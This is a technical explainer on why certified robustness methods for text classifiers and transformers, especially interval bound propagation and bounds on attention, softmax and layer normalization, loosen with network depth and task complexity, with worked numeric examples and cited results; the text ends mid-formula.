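# Why certified robustness methods may not scale with network depth and task complexity in language models

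## What a robustness certificate for a text model guarantees

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a neural network gives the right answer for every input in a stated set. A text classifier assigns each text to one of a few classes, and the set usually contains an original text and all the rewordings that should not change its class. Interest in such proofs grew because small changes to an input can make ordinary classifiers fail. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier that correctly marked a film review as negative when it contained the words "I've finally found a movie worse than", but marked it as positive when "discovered" replaced "found".

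Testing can find failures of this kind but cannot show that none remain. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) sorts most defences for text models into three groups: training on altered texts, detecting or controlling the alterations, and certification. Most of the work is on training with altered texts, which often helps, but a stronger search may still find a rewording that breaks the model. Only a certificate rules that out. The certificates that Jia and colleagues produced in 2019 covered small networks. Whether such methods can scale to deeper language models and harder tasks depends on exactly what a certificate guarantees and what the lack of one means.

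### From words to class scores

A text classifier first looks up each word in a table that assigns it a vector, a list of typically a few hundred numbers, so a text of n words becomes a grid with n rows. A series of layers then transforms this grid. The simplest kind of layer multiplies the numbers by learned weights, adds up the products, and applies a nonlinear function to each sum. The most common function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

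Each layer of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, has two parts. The first, attention, replaces each word's vector with a weighted average of all the words' vectors, using weights computed from the vectors themselves. The second is a small ReLU network that processes each word's vector separately. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) set out to verify classifiers that apply these two operations N times, where N is the model's depth. The classifiers then combine the word vectors into a single vector with one score per class and output the class with the highest score. The paper covers depths of one to six, while large language models commonly have several dozen layers.

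The difficulty of certification comes entirely from the network's nonlinear steps, and each layer adds more of them. If every step were linear, the network would reduce to a single linear function however many layers it had, and finding its worst case over a simple set of inputs would take one short calculation.

### The set that a certificate must cover

If the allowed swaps in the text "the best films ever made" are "better" for "best", "movies" for "films" and "delivered" for "made", three words have two options each. The perturbation set, the collection of inputs that a certificate must cover, therefore contains 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 texts, including the original. A certificate for this text guarantees that the classifier is right on all eight, including the clumsy "the better movies ever delivered".

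Eight texts are easy to check one by one, but real perturbation sets are far larger because the count multiplies with every word. Jia and colleagues allowed each word up to eight substitutes, taken from its nearest neighbours in a vector space built to keep antonyms apart. They then dropped substitutes that were too unlikely in context according to a language model. On IMDB, a standard collection of film reviews, the median review then has 10^31 variants and the largest count is 10^271. A computer testing a billion variants per second would need about 300 trillion years for the median review.

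Giving all synonyms the same vector would ensure that swapping them never changed a model's output, but it would also merge words with opposite meanings, because near-synonyms form long chains. Jia and colleagues found that 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary would end up in one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". A sentiment classifier built on such vectors could not tell these words apart.

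A certification method can draw a box around the vectors of a word and its substitutes. If it proves that the classifier is right for every point in every word's box, the proof covers all combinations of swaps without listing them. But the boxes also contain points that correspond to no word, and the classifier may be wrong at one of these points. The proof then fails even if the classifier is right on every real rewording. The boxes therefore introduce some looseness before the first layer computes anything.

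Many researchers define the set by distance alone instead of by synonyms, including every input whose word vectors lie within some radius ε of the original ones. This simplifies the mathematics but can make a certificate look stronger than it is. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) carried certification through to the output of GPT-2 small, a language model with twelve layers and 124 million parameters. By the paper's own calibration, its radii of 0.001 to 0.002 are only 3 to 7 percent of the distance to the nearest swap of one token (a word or piece of a word) for another. None of the infinitely many points covered by a certificate at that radius is an actual rewording of the text.

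### Margin, radius and four kinds of accuracy

The quantity that a certificate bounds is the margin, the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival class. Write f_y(x) for the score of the correct class y on input x, f_k(x) for the score of a rival k, and B for the perturbation set. The classifier is robust on B exactly when

min over x in B of [ f_y(x) − f_k(x) ] > 0, for every rival k.

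Most methods cannot compute this minimum, so they compute a lower bound on it instead. Suppose the correct class leads by at least 0.8 on every text in the set. A lower bound of 0.3 is enough to prove robustness, but a looser method might give −0.5 for the same network and fail to prove it. When the size of the set is adjustable, the certified radius is the largest size for which a method can still prove robustness. It depends on the method as well as the model, and it never exceeds the true radius of robustness.

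These notions give four accuracies over a whole test set. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every change in the perturbation set. With 10^31 variants per text, nobody can measure robust accuracy directly, so researchers bound it from above and below.

From above comes attack accuracy, which is accuracy on the worst changes that a search finds. Jia and colleagues used a genetic algorithm that keeps 60 candidate rewordings of each text and recombines them over 40 rounds. The search can overlook a harmful rewording, so its figure can only be too high. From below comes certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a method proves correct under every change. Because the original text belongs to its own perturbation set, the four stand in a fixed order:

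certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ attack accuracy ≤ clean accuracy.

Certified accuracy can be far below accuracy under attack. One attention-based model that Jia and colleagues trained on randomly reworded examples had 70.8 percent accuracy under attack and 1.4 percent certified accuracy, and its robust accuracy could lie anywhere in between. Certified accuracy also means little without the set of perturbations it covers. *CluCERT* (2025), a paper on certifying large language models, defines certified accuracy at a given level as the share of inputs whose certified radius reaches that level, so each model has a falling curve instead of a single number.

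### What a failed proof means

A method is sound if it never certifies an input whose perturbation set contains an error. It is complete if, in addition, it fails to certify an input only when such an error exists. Nearly every method fast enough for networks of useful size is sound but incomplete. As Li, Xie and Li (2020) point out in *SoK*, a survey of the field, when such a method fails to certify an input, either the model is fragile there or the bound is too loose, and the result doesn't show which. Liu and colleagues call the second case a false alarm.

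Certified accuracy may fall with depth because deeper models are more fragile, which would have to be fixed in the models themselves. But it may also fall because the bounds loosen, in which case a deep model may be robust even though no available method can show it.

When a verifier (a program that searches for certificates) fails to certify an ordinary network, it is hard to tell whether the network is not robust or the verifier is too weak, because nobody has the right answer to compare with. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by building networks that are robust by design. In one construction, the first layers map the entire perturbation set to a single point, so the network's output cannot vary. They produced 225 robust test cases and gave each verifier ten minutes per case. The strongest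 verifier, α,β-CROWN, certified 193 and failed on the other 32, even though those networks were robust too. Twelve of the failures were cases where the perturbation set reached almost to the edge of what the network tolerates, and ten involved convolutional networks in which pairs of neurons vary together in a way that simple bounds ignore. These networks are small and artificial, so the 14 percent failure rate can't be applied to language models, but it shows that even the best tool can fail to certify robust networks on small problems.

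Soundness is a property of the mathematics, and the programs that implement it can still have errors. Troxell and colleagues found that a bug in a widely used verifier could make it report a proof where an error existed, because it kept only the result for the last of several conditions it checked. The developers have since fixed it. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list incorrect results or missing counterexamples for eight of the thirteen tools in the field's annual contest. One early prototype had 955, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, had one. Rounding can also cause errors, since most proofs assume exact real numbers and computers do not use them. Zhang and colleagues' results for the whole of GPT-2 fall short of proof because the researchers estimated part of the error from samples and doubled it for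 safety, though they found no counterexample in 450 checks.

### Exact methods, relaxations and sampling

Methods of certification fall into three families, which differ in what they give up.

Exact verification is slow, but it is sound and complete, meaning that it always determines correctly whether the smallest margin is positive. The leading tools use branch and bound. They first compute a bound that is quick to obtain, and if it is inconclusive, they pick one ReLU and split the problem into two cases, one where its input is negative and one where it is positive. The ReLU is linear within each case, so the bounds tighten. The tools keep splitting until they have resolved every case, and the number of cases can double with each split. The problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential running time in the worst case. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026)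 proves that exact bounding is already NP-hard for one attention head and two varying words. Li and colleagues, whose survey includes tools up to 2022, put the practical limit at roughly 10,000 neurons and six layers for networks without special training.

In the more recent 2026 competition, the text benchmark is a network with two layers and about 4,000 parameters. A language model first condenses each sentence into 30 numbers, and the proof starts from those numbers, so the guarantee does not cover the deep part of the system. The competition's vision transformers have two and three layers because their designers expected difficulty and deliberately kept them shallow and narrow. The benchmarks also include an image classifier with 138 million parameters, so size alone is not the obstacle, though some of that classifier's tasks alter only a single pixel. Exact methods can also run out of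 time. For one image classifier with 85.37 percent clean accuracy, α,β-CROWN certified 60.28 percent of the test images and reached its limit of 1,000 seconds on another 14.33 percent, so the network's robust accuracy is known only to be between about 60 and 75 percent.

Relaxation gives up completeness. It replaces the exact set of values that the network can produce with a larger, simpler set, such as a box, and checks the margin there. If the larger set is safe, so is the exact one. These methods run in polynomial time and produce most certificates for transformers. Some of their looseness is unavoidable. Li and colleagues cite a theorem that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a certified radius within any constant factor of the true one. The theorem concerns worst cases, and a particular network may be much easier to certify tightly, which is why special training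 can help.

Certificates based on sampling hold with high probability rather than certainty. The best-known method, randomized smoothing, classifies many randomly altered copies of a text, takes the majority answer, and uses the vote to calculate how much the text could change without changing that answer. The probability is fixed in advance, for example at 99.9 percent, and the guarantee covers the voting procedure as a whole, not a single run of the underlying model. The method needs only the model's answers. *CluCERT* applies this approach to ChatGPT-3.5 with 1,000 reworded copies of each input.

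### Two directions of growth

Certification has to scale with both the depth of a language model and the complexity of its task. A bound that loosens a little at each layer may be adequate after three layers but useless after thirty, and Li and colleagues report that linear relaxations give no meaningful certificates for networks deeper than about ten layers. Tasks become more complex as texts get longer, edits go beyond synonyms to insertions, deletions and paraphrases, and outputs become translations or essays instead of the two or three labels that early certificates covered. Jia and colleagues left open whether their bounds could be useful for translation. Even word substitution remains an active research problem. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) introduces a new method for it and reports gains of up to 23.4 percent in certified accuracy over earlier methods.

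A certification method can fail to scale in three ways. Its bounds can be so loose that it proves almost nothing, and certified accuracy drops to near zero. It can require too much computation, as exact verification does when the number of cases multiplies. Or it can work only on models that have lost clean accuracy, which is easier to miss because certified accuracy can still look respectable. For example, a classifier that calls every review positive is perfectly robust, and the proof is trivial. On a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, its certified accuracy and clean accuracy are both 50 percent.

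## How interval bounds loosen from layer to layer

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the simplest relaxation. It computes a lower and an upper limit for each neuron's value, layer by layer, ending with the class scores. The method is sound, and Morawiecki, Śmieja and colleagues (2019) note in *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* that it needs only two forward passes through the network. IBP finds the tightest possible interval for each neuron in a single layer, but its intervals become too wide when one layer feeds another, and the excess multiplies with depth.

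### The rules for one layer

IBP describes each interval by a centre c and a radius r, so the value lies between c − r and c + r. The intervals of all the neurons in a layer form a box. For a text, the first box encloses the vectors of each word and its substitutes, so a word without substitutes has radius 0.

An affine layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector b. The rule for it is

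new centre = Wc + b, new radius = |W|r,

where |W| is the matrix W with every minus sign removed. The signs go because the limits have to allow for the worst case, in which each input moves in whichever direction pushes the sum further out. ReLU never falls when its input rises, so the two limits simply pass through it, and an interval from l to u becomes one from max(0, l) to max(0, u).

Suppose a neuron computes 2x − y + 1, where x lies within 0.5 of 1 and y lies within 1 of 3. The new centre is 2 − 3 + 1 = 0 and the new radius is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 2, so the sum lies between −2 and 2. After ReLU it lies between 0 and 2, which halves the radius to 1. ReLU leaves an interval entirely above zero unchanged and shrinks one entirely below zero to the single value 0. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) proves that ReLU halves the width on average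 when weights are drawn at random and symmetrically around zero.

At the last layer, IBP's lower bound on the margin is the lowest possible score of the correct class minus the highest possible score of the rival.

### Lost cancellation

A box gives the range of each value but not how the values vary together. *Make Interval Bound Propagation Great Again* (Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the loss with two expressions, A = 1 + x + 2y and B = 1 − x − 2y + z, where x, y and z each lie between −1 and 1. A ranges from −2 to 4 and B from −3 to 5, so adding the two ranges gives −5 to 9 for A + B. But x and y cancel in the sum, which equals 2 + z and ranges only from 1 to 3. The computed interval is seven times too wide because the calculation allows x to be 1 in A and −1 in B at the same time.

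Interval bound propagation (IBP) loses cancellations whenever a layer combines neurons that share inputs. Take the layer W = [[1, 1], [1, −1]], which turns two numbers x₁ and x₂ into their sum and their difference, and let each input range from −1 to 1. The sum and the difference each range from −2 to 2, and IBP gives exactly these limits. But the two outputs cannot both equal 2, because x₁ would then have to be 2, which is outside its range. The possible outputs form a diamond with corners at (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2), which fills half of the box that IBP computes.

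Applying W a second time gives (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁ as the first output and 2x₂ as the second, so both range from −2 to 2. IBP starts from the full box, including the corners outside the diamond, so it gives −4 to 4, twice the true radius.

For any two linear layers, the combined effect is that of the single matrix W₂W₁. Hence

exact radius = |W₂W₁|r, IBP radius = |W₂||W₁|r.

Each entry of W₂W₁ sums the weights of all the paths from one input to one output, with one path through each hidden neuron. Paths with opposite signs cancel in the exact calculation, but IBP adds their absolute values. In the example, x₂ reaches the first output by two paths with weights 1 and −1, which sum to 0, but IBP gives 2.

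*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) proves the corresponding formulas for any number of linear layers. The exact box and IBP's box always have the same centre, so IBP's error is entirely in the radius. With two layers, the radii agree for every input box only if all paths of nonzero weight between any given input and output have the same sign. Networks with no negative weights satisfy this condition, but they can express much less than unrestricted networks.

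This error comes from the method, not the difficulty of the problem, since one short calculation certifies a linear network exactly. The boxes drawn between layers cause it. A box at the end adds no error, because robustness depends only on the smallest margin. Mao and colleagues give an example of a small ReLU network in which the rival class scores at least 0.3 below the correct class over the whole input box. The IBP bounds allow the rival to score 0.6 above the correct class, so the proof fails.

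### The wrapping effect

Applying W twice doubles both numbers, so the true radius doubles every two layers, while IBP's doubles at every layer. The last column of the table gives the tightness, a ratio that Mao and colleagues introduced to measure this kind of error. It is the width of the best possible interval around an output divided by the width of IBP's interval, so 1 means IBP's interval is exact and a value near 0 means it is too wide to be useful.

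| Layers | Exact radius | IBP radius | Tightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 1/4 |
| 8 | 16 | 256 | 1/16 |
| 12 | 64 | 4,096 | 1/64 |

If the starting box is moved so that one of the final outputs is 100 at the box's centre, that output can be treated as a margin. After twelve layers, the margin's true range is 36 to 164, so it stays positive and the classifier is robust over the box. IBP gives a range of −3,996 to 4,196, which includes negative values, so it cannot certify that robustness.

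W rotates the square by 45 degrees and stretches it by √2. Morawiecki and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a rotation. An upright square must be √2 times as wide as the square it encloses if that square is turned by 45 degrees, and the next rotation starts from the larger square. Numerical analysts call this the wrapping effect, for which Morawiecki and colleagues cite a 1979 work by Ramon Moore. It has long been a problem in computing guaranteed bounds on the solutions of differential equations, where a program moves a set of possible states forward in small time steps and encloses the result in a new box after each step. Krukowski and colleagues point out that smaller steps, which should make the answer more accurate, increase the overestimate because the program wraps more often. Adding layers to a network increases the overestimate in the same way.

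### Wide layers with random weights

With two neurons per layer, the bounds loosen only slightly. But layers in language models are hundreds or thousands of neurons wide, so each output depends on each input through that many paths.

Krukowski and colleagues analyzed random orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector and are a natural way to initialize deep networks. Each row of such a matrix is a random vector of length 1. Its n entries have a typical size of 1/√n, and their absolute values add up to about √(2n/π). The layer multiplies the IBP radius by this sum, which is about 22 at n = 768, the width of GPT-2 small.

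Length-preserving maps applied in sequence also preserve length, so the exact box's radius rises to about 22 after the first layer and is still about 22 after the twelfth. The IBP radius after twelve layers is 22^12, or roughly 10^16. IBP's interval is therefore about 600 trillion times too wide, even though nothing in the network magnifies the length of any change.

Independent Gaussian weights, the other standard choice, give a similar result. With n hidden neurons, each entry of W₂W₁ is a sum of n random products, about half of them negative. Such a sum behaves like a random walk and has a typical size proportional to √n, while the sum of the absolute values is proportional to n. For weights with variance 1, the averages are about √(2n/π) and exactly 2n/π. Dividing the first by the second gives the tightness of a two-layer linear network,

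τ(n) ≈ √(π/(2n)).

The exact formula of Mao and colleagues is τ(n) = √π Γ((n+1)/2) / (n Γ(n/2)), where Γ is the gamma function, a smooth extension of the factorial. At a width of 500, τ is 0.056, so IBP's interval is about 18 times too wide after only two layers. Strictly, τ is the average exact width divided by the average IBP width, not the average of the ratio over many networks.

Depth does much more harm than width. For a linear network with L layers whose narrowest hidden layer has d neurons, Mao and colleagues prove that

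τ ≤ τ(d)^⌊L/2⌋,

where ⌊L/2⌋ is half of L, rounded down. The exponent is L/2 rather than L because the proof groups the layers in pairs and counts only the cancellation lost within each pair. The true tightness may be lower still. These are the values for several widths:

| Width | Tightness after 2 layers | Upper limit after 12 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 0.125 | 4 × 10^−6 |
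| 500 | 0.056 | 3 × 10^−8 |
| 768 | 0.045 | 9 × 10^−9 |

At a width of 500 and a depth of twelve, the IBP interval is more than 30 million times too wide. Even with only ten neurons per layer, it is 300 times too wide. Doubling the width divides the tightness of a pair of layers by about 1.4, whereas doubling the depth squares the limit in the last column. Mao and colleagues have since formalized all their theorems and proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

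### ReLU networks before training

ReLU might change how the bounds loosen, since it narrows intervals and switches many neurons off. Testing this requires measuring tightness, but computing the best possible interval for a ReLU network is generally intractable, so Mao and colleagues measure tightness locally. In a small enough box around an input, every ReLU stays either on or off, so the network is linear there, and the formulas for linear networks apply once the neurons that are off are removed.

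In a comparison with exact calculations on a small three-layer image network, this local measure had an error of at most 0.5 percent for handwritten digits up to a radius of 0.05, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The error reached 2.2 percent at a radius of 0.1. The local measure therefore seems safe to use for small perturbations, at least in networks small enough to check.

In a two-layer ReLU network with random Gaussian weights, each hidden neuron is off with probability one half. This removes half of the paths, so the network behaves like a linear one of half the width. Mao and colleagues prove that its tightness is higher than that of a linear network of the same width, by a factor that approaches √2 ≈ 1.414 as the width grows. Their simulations gave 1.417 for a fully connected network and 1.423 for a convolutional one, which does not quite meet the assumptions of the proof. At a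 width of 500, the ReLU raises the tightness only from 0.056 to about 0.079.

In untrained versions of a standard seven-layer image network, tightness fell polynomially with width and exponentially with depth, with or without ReLU. ReLU somewhat reduces the tightness lost at each step but doesn't change the pattern.

Shi and colleagues measured how much the average IBP width grows from one layer to the next in an untrained ReLU network. With orthogonal weights and 576 inputs to each neuron, it grew by a factor of 9.58, close to the theoretical value of 9.6. The formula for linear orthogonal layers gives 19.1 at n = 576, and ReLU halves it.

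With Xavier initialization, another common way of drawing the initial weights, the factor is √n/4. One fully connected layer with 32,768 inputs makes the intervals 45 times wider. Multiplying the factors for all six hidden layers of the seven-layer image network gives more than 100,000. The exact intervals can widen too, so not all of this growth is looseness, and width alone is a poor measure of how tight a bound is.

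### Why rescaling the weights does not help

Smaller initial weights can keep the intervals from exploding before training. Shi and colleagues proposed drawing the weights of a layer with n inputs from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation √(2π)/n. This makes the growth factor exactly 1, so the average IBP width starts out the same at any depth. They introduced this method to stabilize the start of training with interval bounds, because exploding intervals had forced earlier researchers to use very long training schedules.

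Rescaling the weights does not tighten the bounds relative to the exact radius. Multiplying all the weights of a linear layer by a positive number s multiplies both the exact radius and the IBP radius by s, so their ratio stays the same. ReLU preserves this ratio too, because ReLU(sx) = s·ReLU(x). The theorems for Gaussian weights therefore hold for every variance.

In the worked example, halving every entry of W keeps the IBP radius at 1 through all twelve layers. It also shrinks the exact radius to 1/64 and the margin at the centre of the box from 100 to about 0.024. IBP's lower limit on the margin is still negative, at about −0.98, and the proof fails as before.

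Mao and colleagues observed the same thing in image networks initialized with Shi and colleagues' method. As they added layers, tightness fell exponentially, but the worst-case loss computed from the IBP intervals improved slightly, so one could not detect the problem from that loss alone.

Residual connections, which transformers use throughout, complicate the argument because they add a layer's input back to its output. Shrinking the layer's weights then changes the balance between the two parts of the sum. This changes the function itself, and the tightness may also change. Under IBP, the widths of the two parts add up. Shi and colleagues calculate that the interval doubles at every residual connection even when the layer's own growth factor is 1. Halving the weights that follow each connection removes this doubling, but again controls only the width.

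### Trained networks

The theorems apply to linear networks with independent random weights, so the factors of 22 per layer and 30 million at depth twelve were not measured on any trained language model. Training makes weights depend on one another, which can greatly change tightness. Training against interval bounds can bring tightness close to 1.

Krukowski and colleagues provide some direct evidence from ordinary training. They trained image classifiers with four to seven layers and picked inputs close to the border between two classes. They drew a box around each input and compared IBP's output intervals with the spread of the outputs at 1,000 random points in the box. Even for moderate perturbations, IBP's interval for a class probability often ran from 0 to 1, so it ruled out no possible value.

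They also ran affine arithmetic, a sound method that tracks linear dependence between values. On the seven-layer networks for handwritten digits, its intervals were close to the sampled spread. The true interval must be at least as wide as the sampled spread and no wider than the affine arithmetic interval, so most of the extra width under IBP came from looseness rather than real sensitivity. The gap was largest in networks trained without interval bounds. However, the inputs were blends of real images and not necessarily images from the datasets.

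None of these networks uses attention. The affine rule applies to multiplication by fixed weights, but attention multiplies values that all change with the input, and its output depends on how they change together.

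## Why attention is hard to bound

An attention head computes its weights from the text, so changing a word alters both the values it averages and the weight on each. Interval arithmetic bounds each step correctly, but the bounds loosen with each step because it treats numbers computed from the same words as if they varied independently.

### One head, step by step

A transformer layer runs several heads side by side. GPT-2 small has twelve in each of its twelve layers. For position i in the text, a head multiplies the word vector xᵢ by a learned matrix to get a query q. It also computes a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ from every word vector xⱼ, using two more matrices. It then calculates

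score sⱼ = q · kⱼ / √d,

weight aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / [exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ)],

output = a₁v₁ + … + aₙvₙ,

where d is the number of entries in the query, 64 in GPT-2 small. The score measures how well word j matches the query. The formula for the weights, called the softmax, turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1.

Attention first multiplies the word vectors by fixed matrices to get queries, keys and values. The affine rule applies, so the interval for each number is exact if the word vectors can take any value in their boxes. But the resulting box lets queries, keys and values vary independently, even though a word's key and value are computed from the same vector. The key helps determine how much weight the word gets, and the value determines what it contributes.

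The score needs a rule for multiplying two uncertain numbers. Jia and colleagues use the fact that a product of two intervals takes its extreme values at the corners. If the factors lie between l₁ and u₁ and between l₂ and u₂, the limits are the smallest and largest of

l₁l₂, l₁u₂, u₁l₂, u₁u₂.

If one factor lies between 1 and 3 and the other between −2 and 1, the products of their endpoints are −2, 1, −6 and 3, so the product lies between −6 and 3. For a dot product, the rule adds up the lower limits of the d separate products and, separately, their upper limits.

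The corner rule is exact for one product of independent factors, but attention rarely has this form. A word usually attends to itself as well as to others, so the query and one of the keys come from the same vector. In the simplest case, the product is x times x, with x between −1 and 1. The rule gives a range of −1 to 1, although a square cannot be negative. The 64 entries of a query also depend on the same word vector, so they generally cannot all take their worst values at once.

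Bounding each score with a separate interval also makes the bounds looser, because all the scores depend on the same query. If a change in the query raises every score by the same amount, the attention weights stay the same, since the softmax depends only on differences between scores. Separate intervals still include cases where one score rises while another falls, even when no query could produce that combination.

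Zhang and colleagues avoid this loss by storing each score as a polynomial in the original perturbations, so that shared terms cancel when one score is subtracted from another. They tested the method on the first layer of a small transformer by trying to prove which word gets the most attention. Its success rate was higher than CROWN's by 7.5 to more than 40 percentage points. CROWN is the best-known method that bounds each value by linear functions of earlier ones. Keeping the polynomials exact takes a lot of computation, because multiplying one with h₁ terms by one with h₂ terms creates h₁h₂ terms. In a deep network, the method has to merge most of these terms into a looser remainder.

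For the softmax, the weight of a word is largest when its own score is as high as possible and all the others are as low as possible:

highest aⱼ = exp(uⱼ) / [exp(uⱼ) + sum of exp(lₘ) over the other words m].

Swapping the upper and lower limits gives the lowest weight. Each limit is exact if the scores vary independently, but the separate intervals ignore that the weights sum to 1. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, three weights lie between 0.5 and 0.7, 0.3 and 0.5, and 0.2 and 0.4. Because the first weight is at least 0.5 and the third is at least 0.2, the second is at most 0.3, so the first word always leads the second by at least 0.2. The intervals alone would allow the two to tie at 0.5. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) finds the same loss of precision when one softmax output is subtracted from another,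 and avoids it by writing both outputs in terms of shared variables.

The last step multiplies weights by values, using the corner rule again, and adds the results. The true output is an average, so each entry lies between the smallest and largest corresponding entries in the values, but the interval for the output can extend well beyond that range.

### Two tokens in numbers

Suppose an attention head reads two tokens, and its queries, keys and values are single numbers. The keys are fixed at 2 and 1 and the values at 4 and 2, while the query varies between 1 and 3. The classifier is right if the output is above 3.

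| Quantity | True range | Interval range |
|---|---|---|
| First score | 2 to 6 | 2 to 6 |
| Second score | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 |
| First score minus second | 1 to 3 | −1 to 5 |
| First weight | 0.73 to 0.95 | 0.27 to 0.99 |
| Second weight | 0.05 to 0.27 | 0.01 to 0.73 |
| Sum of the weights | 1 | 0.28 to 1.72 |
| Output | 3.46 to 3.91 | 1.09 to 5.44 |

The classifier is right for every possible query, but interval bounds fail to prove it. The upper bound of 5.44 is higher than both values being averaged, because it uses weights of 0.99 and 0.73, which cannot occur together. Requiring the weights to sum to 1 narrows the output to between 2.54 and 3.99. This range still includes wrong answers, because the bound allows the first score to be at its lowest when the second is not, which no query can produce.

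A bound can respect both of these constraints and still be loose because it treats a token's weight and value separately. Masoud Ataei's *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* constructs a family of two-token heads that isolates this looseness. In one of these heads, the first token has score t/2 and value −2t, where t is between −0.5 and 0.5, and the second token has score 0 and value −1. The first token's highest value is 1, at t = −0.5, where its weight is only 0.44 and the output is −0.12. Its highest weight is 0.56, at t = 0.5, where its value is −1. A bound that combines the value of 1 with the weight of 0.56 gives 0.12, so it cannot prove that the output is always negative.

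No method that uses only the score intervals and value ranges can give a tighter bound for this head. A head whose token had two coordinates, one setting its score and the other its value, would have the same intervals but could output 0.12, so any bound valid for both heads must allow that output. This limit applies even to Vertex-Softmax, which computes the tightest bound that score intervals permit.

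### Normalization, residual connections and position

Transformers normalize each word vector, usually before or after every attention and feed-forward step. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. The division is hard to bound because the standard deviation depends on the squares of the centred entries. If the range of a centred entry includes zero, the lower bound on its square is zero. When this is true of many entries, the lower bound on the standard deviation is close to zero, so the bounds on the result of the division can be very large.

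In *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured the effect on small transformers trained to judge Yelp reviews. They changed one word at a time and used linear bounds, which are tighter than interval bounds. They then compared the certified radius with the distance to the nearest word in the vocabulary that flipped the prediction.

With standard normalization, the certified radius of a one-layer model averaged 0.13 percent of that distance. Without the division by the standard deviation, it averaged 48 percent, while clean accuracy fell only from 91.7 to 91.5 percent. With two layers, the radius averaged 0.016 percent with the division and 14 percent without it. The averages come from ten reviews, but the difference is far too large for the small sample to explain. The division is easy to remove in a model trained from scratch, but a pretrained language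 model depends on having it.

Normalization also limits how wide the intervals can become. Zhang and colleagues use the fact that a normalized vector with n entries has a mean of 0 and squares that sum to at most n, so no entry can exceed √(n − 1) in magnitude before the learned scale and shift. For GPT-2 small, with 768 entries, the limit is about 28. A verifier that applies this limit after every normalization keeps the widths from growing indefinitely, but an interval from −28 to 28 contains every value the normalized entry could take, so it carries no information about the text.

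At a residual connection, interval bound propagation (IBP) adds the interval widths of the layer's input and output, although both depend on the same vector. If the layer computes −x/2, the sum is x/2, which has half the width of x. IBP instead gives an interval 1.5 times as wide as x's, three times the true width.

Attention also lets one altered word affect the vectors at all positions after a single layer, or at all later positions in a model like GPT-2 that reads from left to right. A method that uses boxes then gives the next layer a box at each of these positions and treats the changes as independent, although a single word caused them all. A method that tracks how the changes are related needs a matrix for every pair of positions, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length.

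These losses compound quickly with depth. Shi and colleagues also applied IBP to Yelp models with one, two and three layers, after removing the division from the normalization. The average certified radius was 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ with one layer, 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ with two and 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ with three. The distance to the nearest word that flipped the prediction stayed close to 1 in all three models. Each extra layer therefore made the bounds at least 300 times looser without making the models noticeably more fragile to single-word swaps.

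Recurrent networks without attention have a similar problem. An LSTM reads a text one word at a time and carries a state forward. At each word, it multiplies parts of the state by gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 computed from the state and the new word. The state and the gates depend on the same earlier words, but the corner rule ignores this dependence at every step. A 300-word review takes 300 steps, even in a one-layer network.

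Jia and colleagues suggest that bounds get looser along these long paths, and their results for film reviews are consistent with this. They trained three kinds of model on randomly reworded examples, and all three had similar accuracy under attack, between 33 and 35 percent. But IBP certified 3.5 percent of reviews for a model that averages word vectors, 0.3 percent for a convolutional network and none for the LSTM.

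### Where the hardness comes from

Ataei proves that the softmax is not the main obstacle to certifying attention, although many researchers think it is. The theory concerns the largest output that a single head can produce in a chosen direction when its tokens vary within given sets. This output could be, for example, the head's direct contribution to a margin. With residual connections, a single head is a natural unit to study because a layer adds its heads' outputs together.

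If the scores vary independently within intervals and the values are fixed, one can find the worst case by sorting the words by value and trying every cut-off, with the scores of the words above it set to their upper limits and the rest to their lower limits. This takes only n + 1 checks for n words, so the softmax adds almost no difficulty.

The problem becomes hard when the query and a key vary together. Their score is a sum of products uᵢQᵢⱼwⱼ, where the numbers uᵢ and wⱼ describe the changes in the query's token and the other token, and Q is a fixed matrix. If every uᵢ and wⱼ can range from −1 to 1, the score reaches its maximum with each of them at one end of its range, and choosing the ends is a combinatorial problem. Ataei shows that this problem can encode maximum cut, the NP-hard task of dividing the nodes of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between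 them. Certification over boxes is therefore NP-hard even with two tokens and fixed values.

Approximating the worst case is also hard. If the score between the two tokens can vary over a range of between 1.12 and 2, then unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always estimate the true worst case to within 1/200 of the output's range. This result, too, concerns worst-case instances.

Fixing the query removes the difficulty. To check whether the output can exceed a number λ, one multiplies through by the denominator of the softmax and asks whether

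exp(s₁)(v₁ − λ) + … + exp(sₙ)(vₙ − λ)

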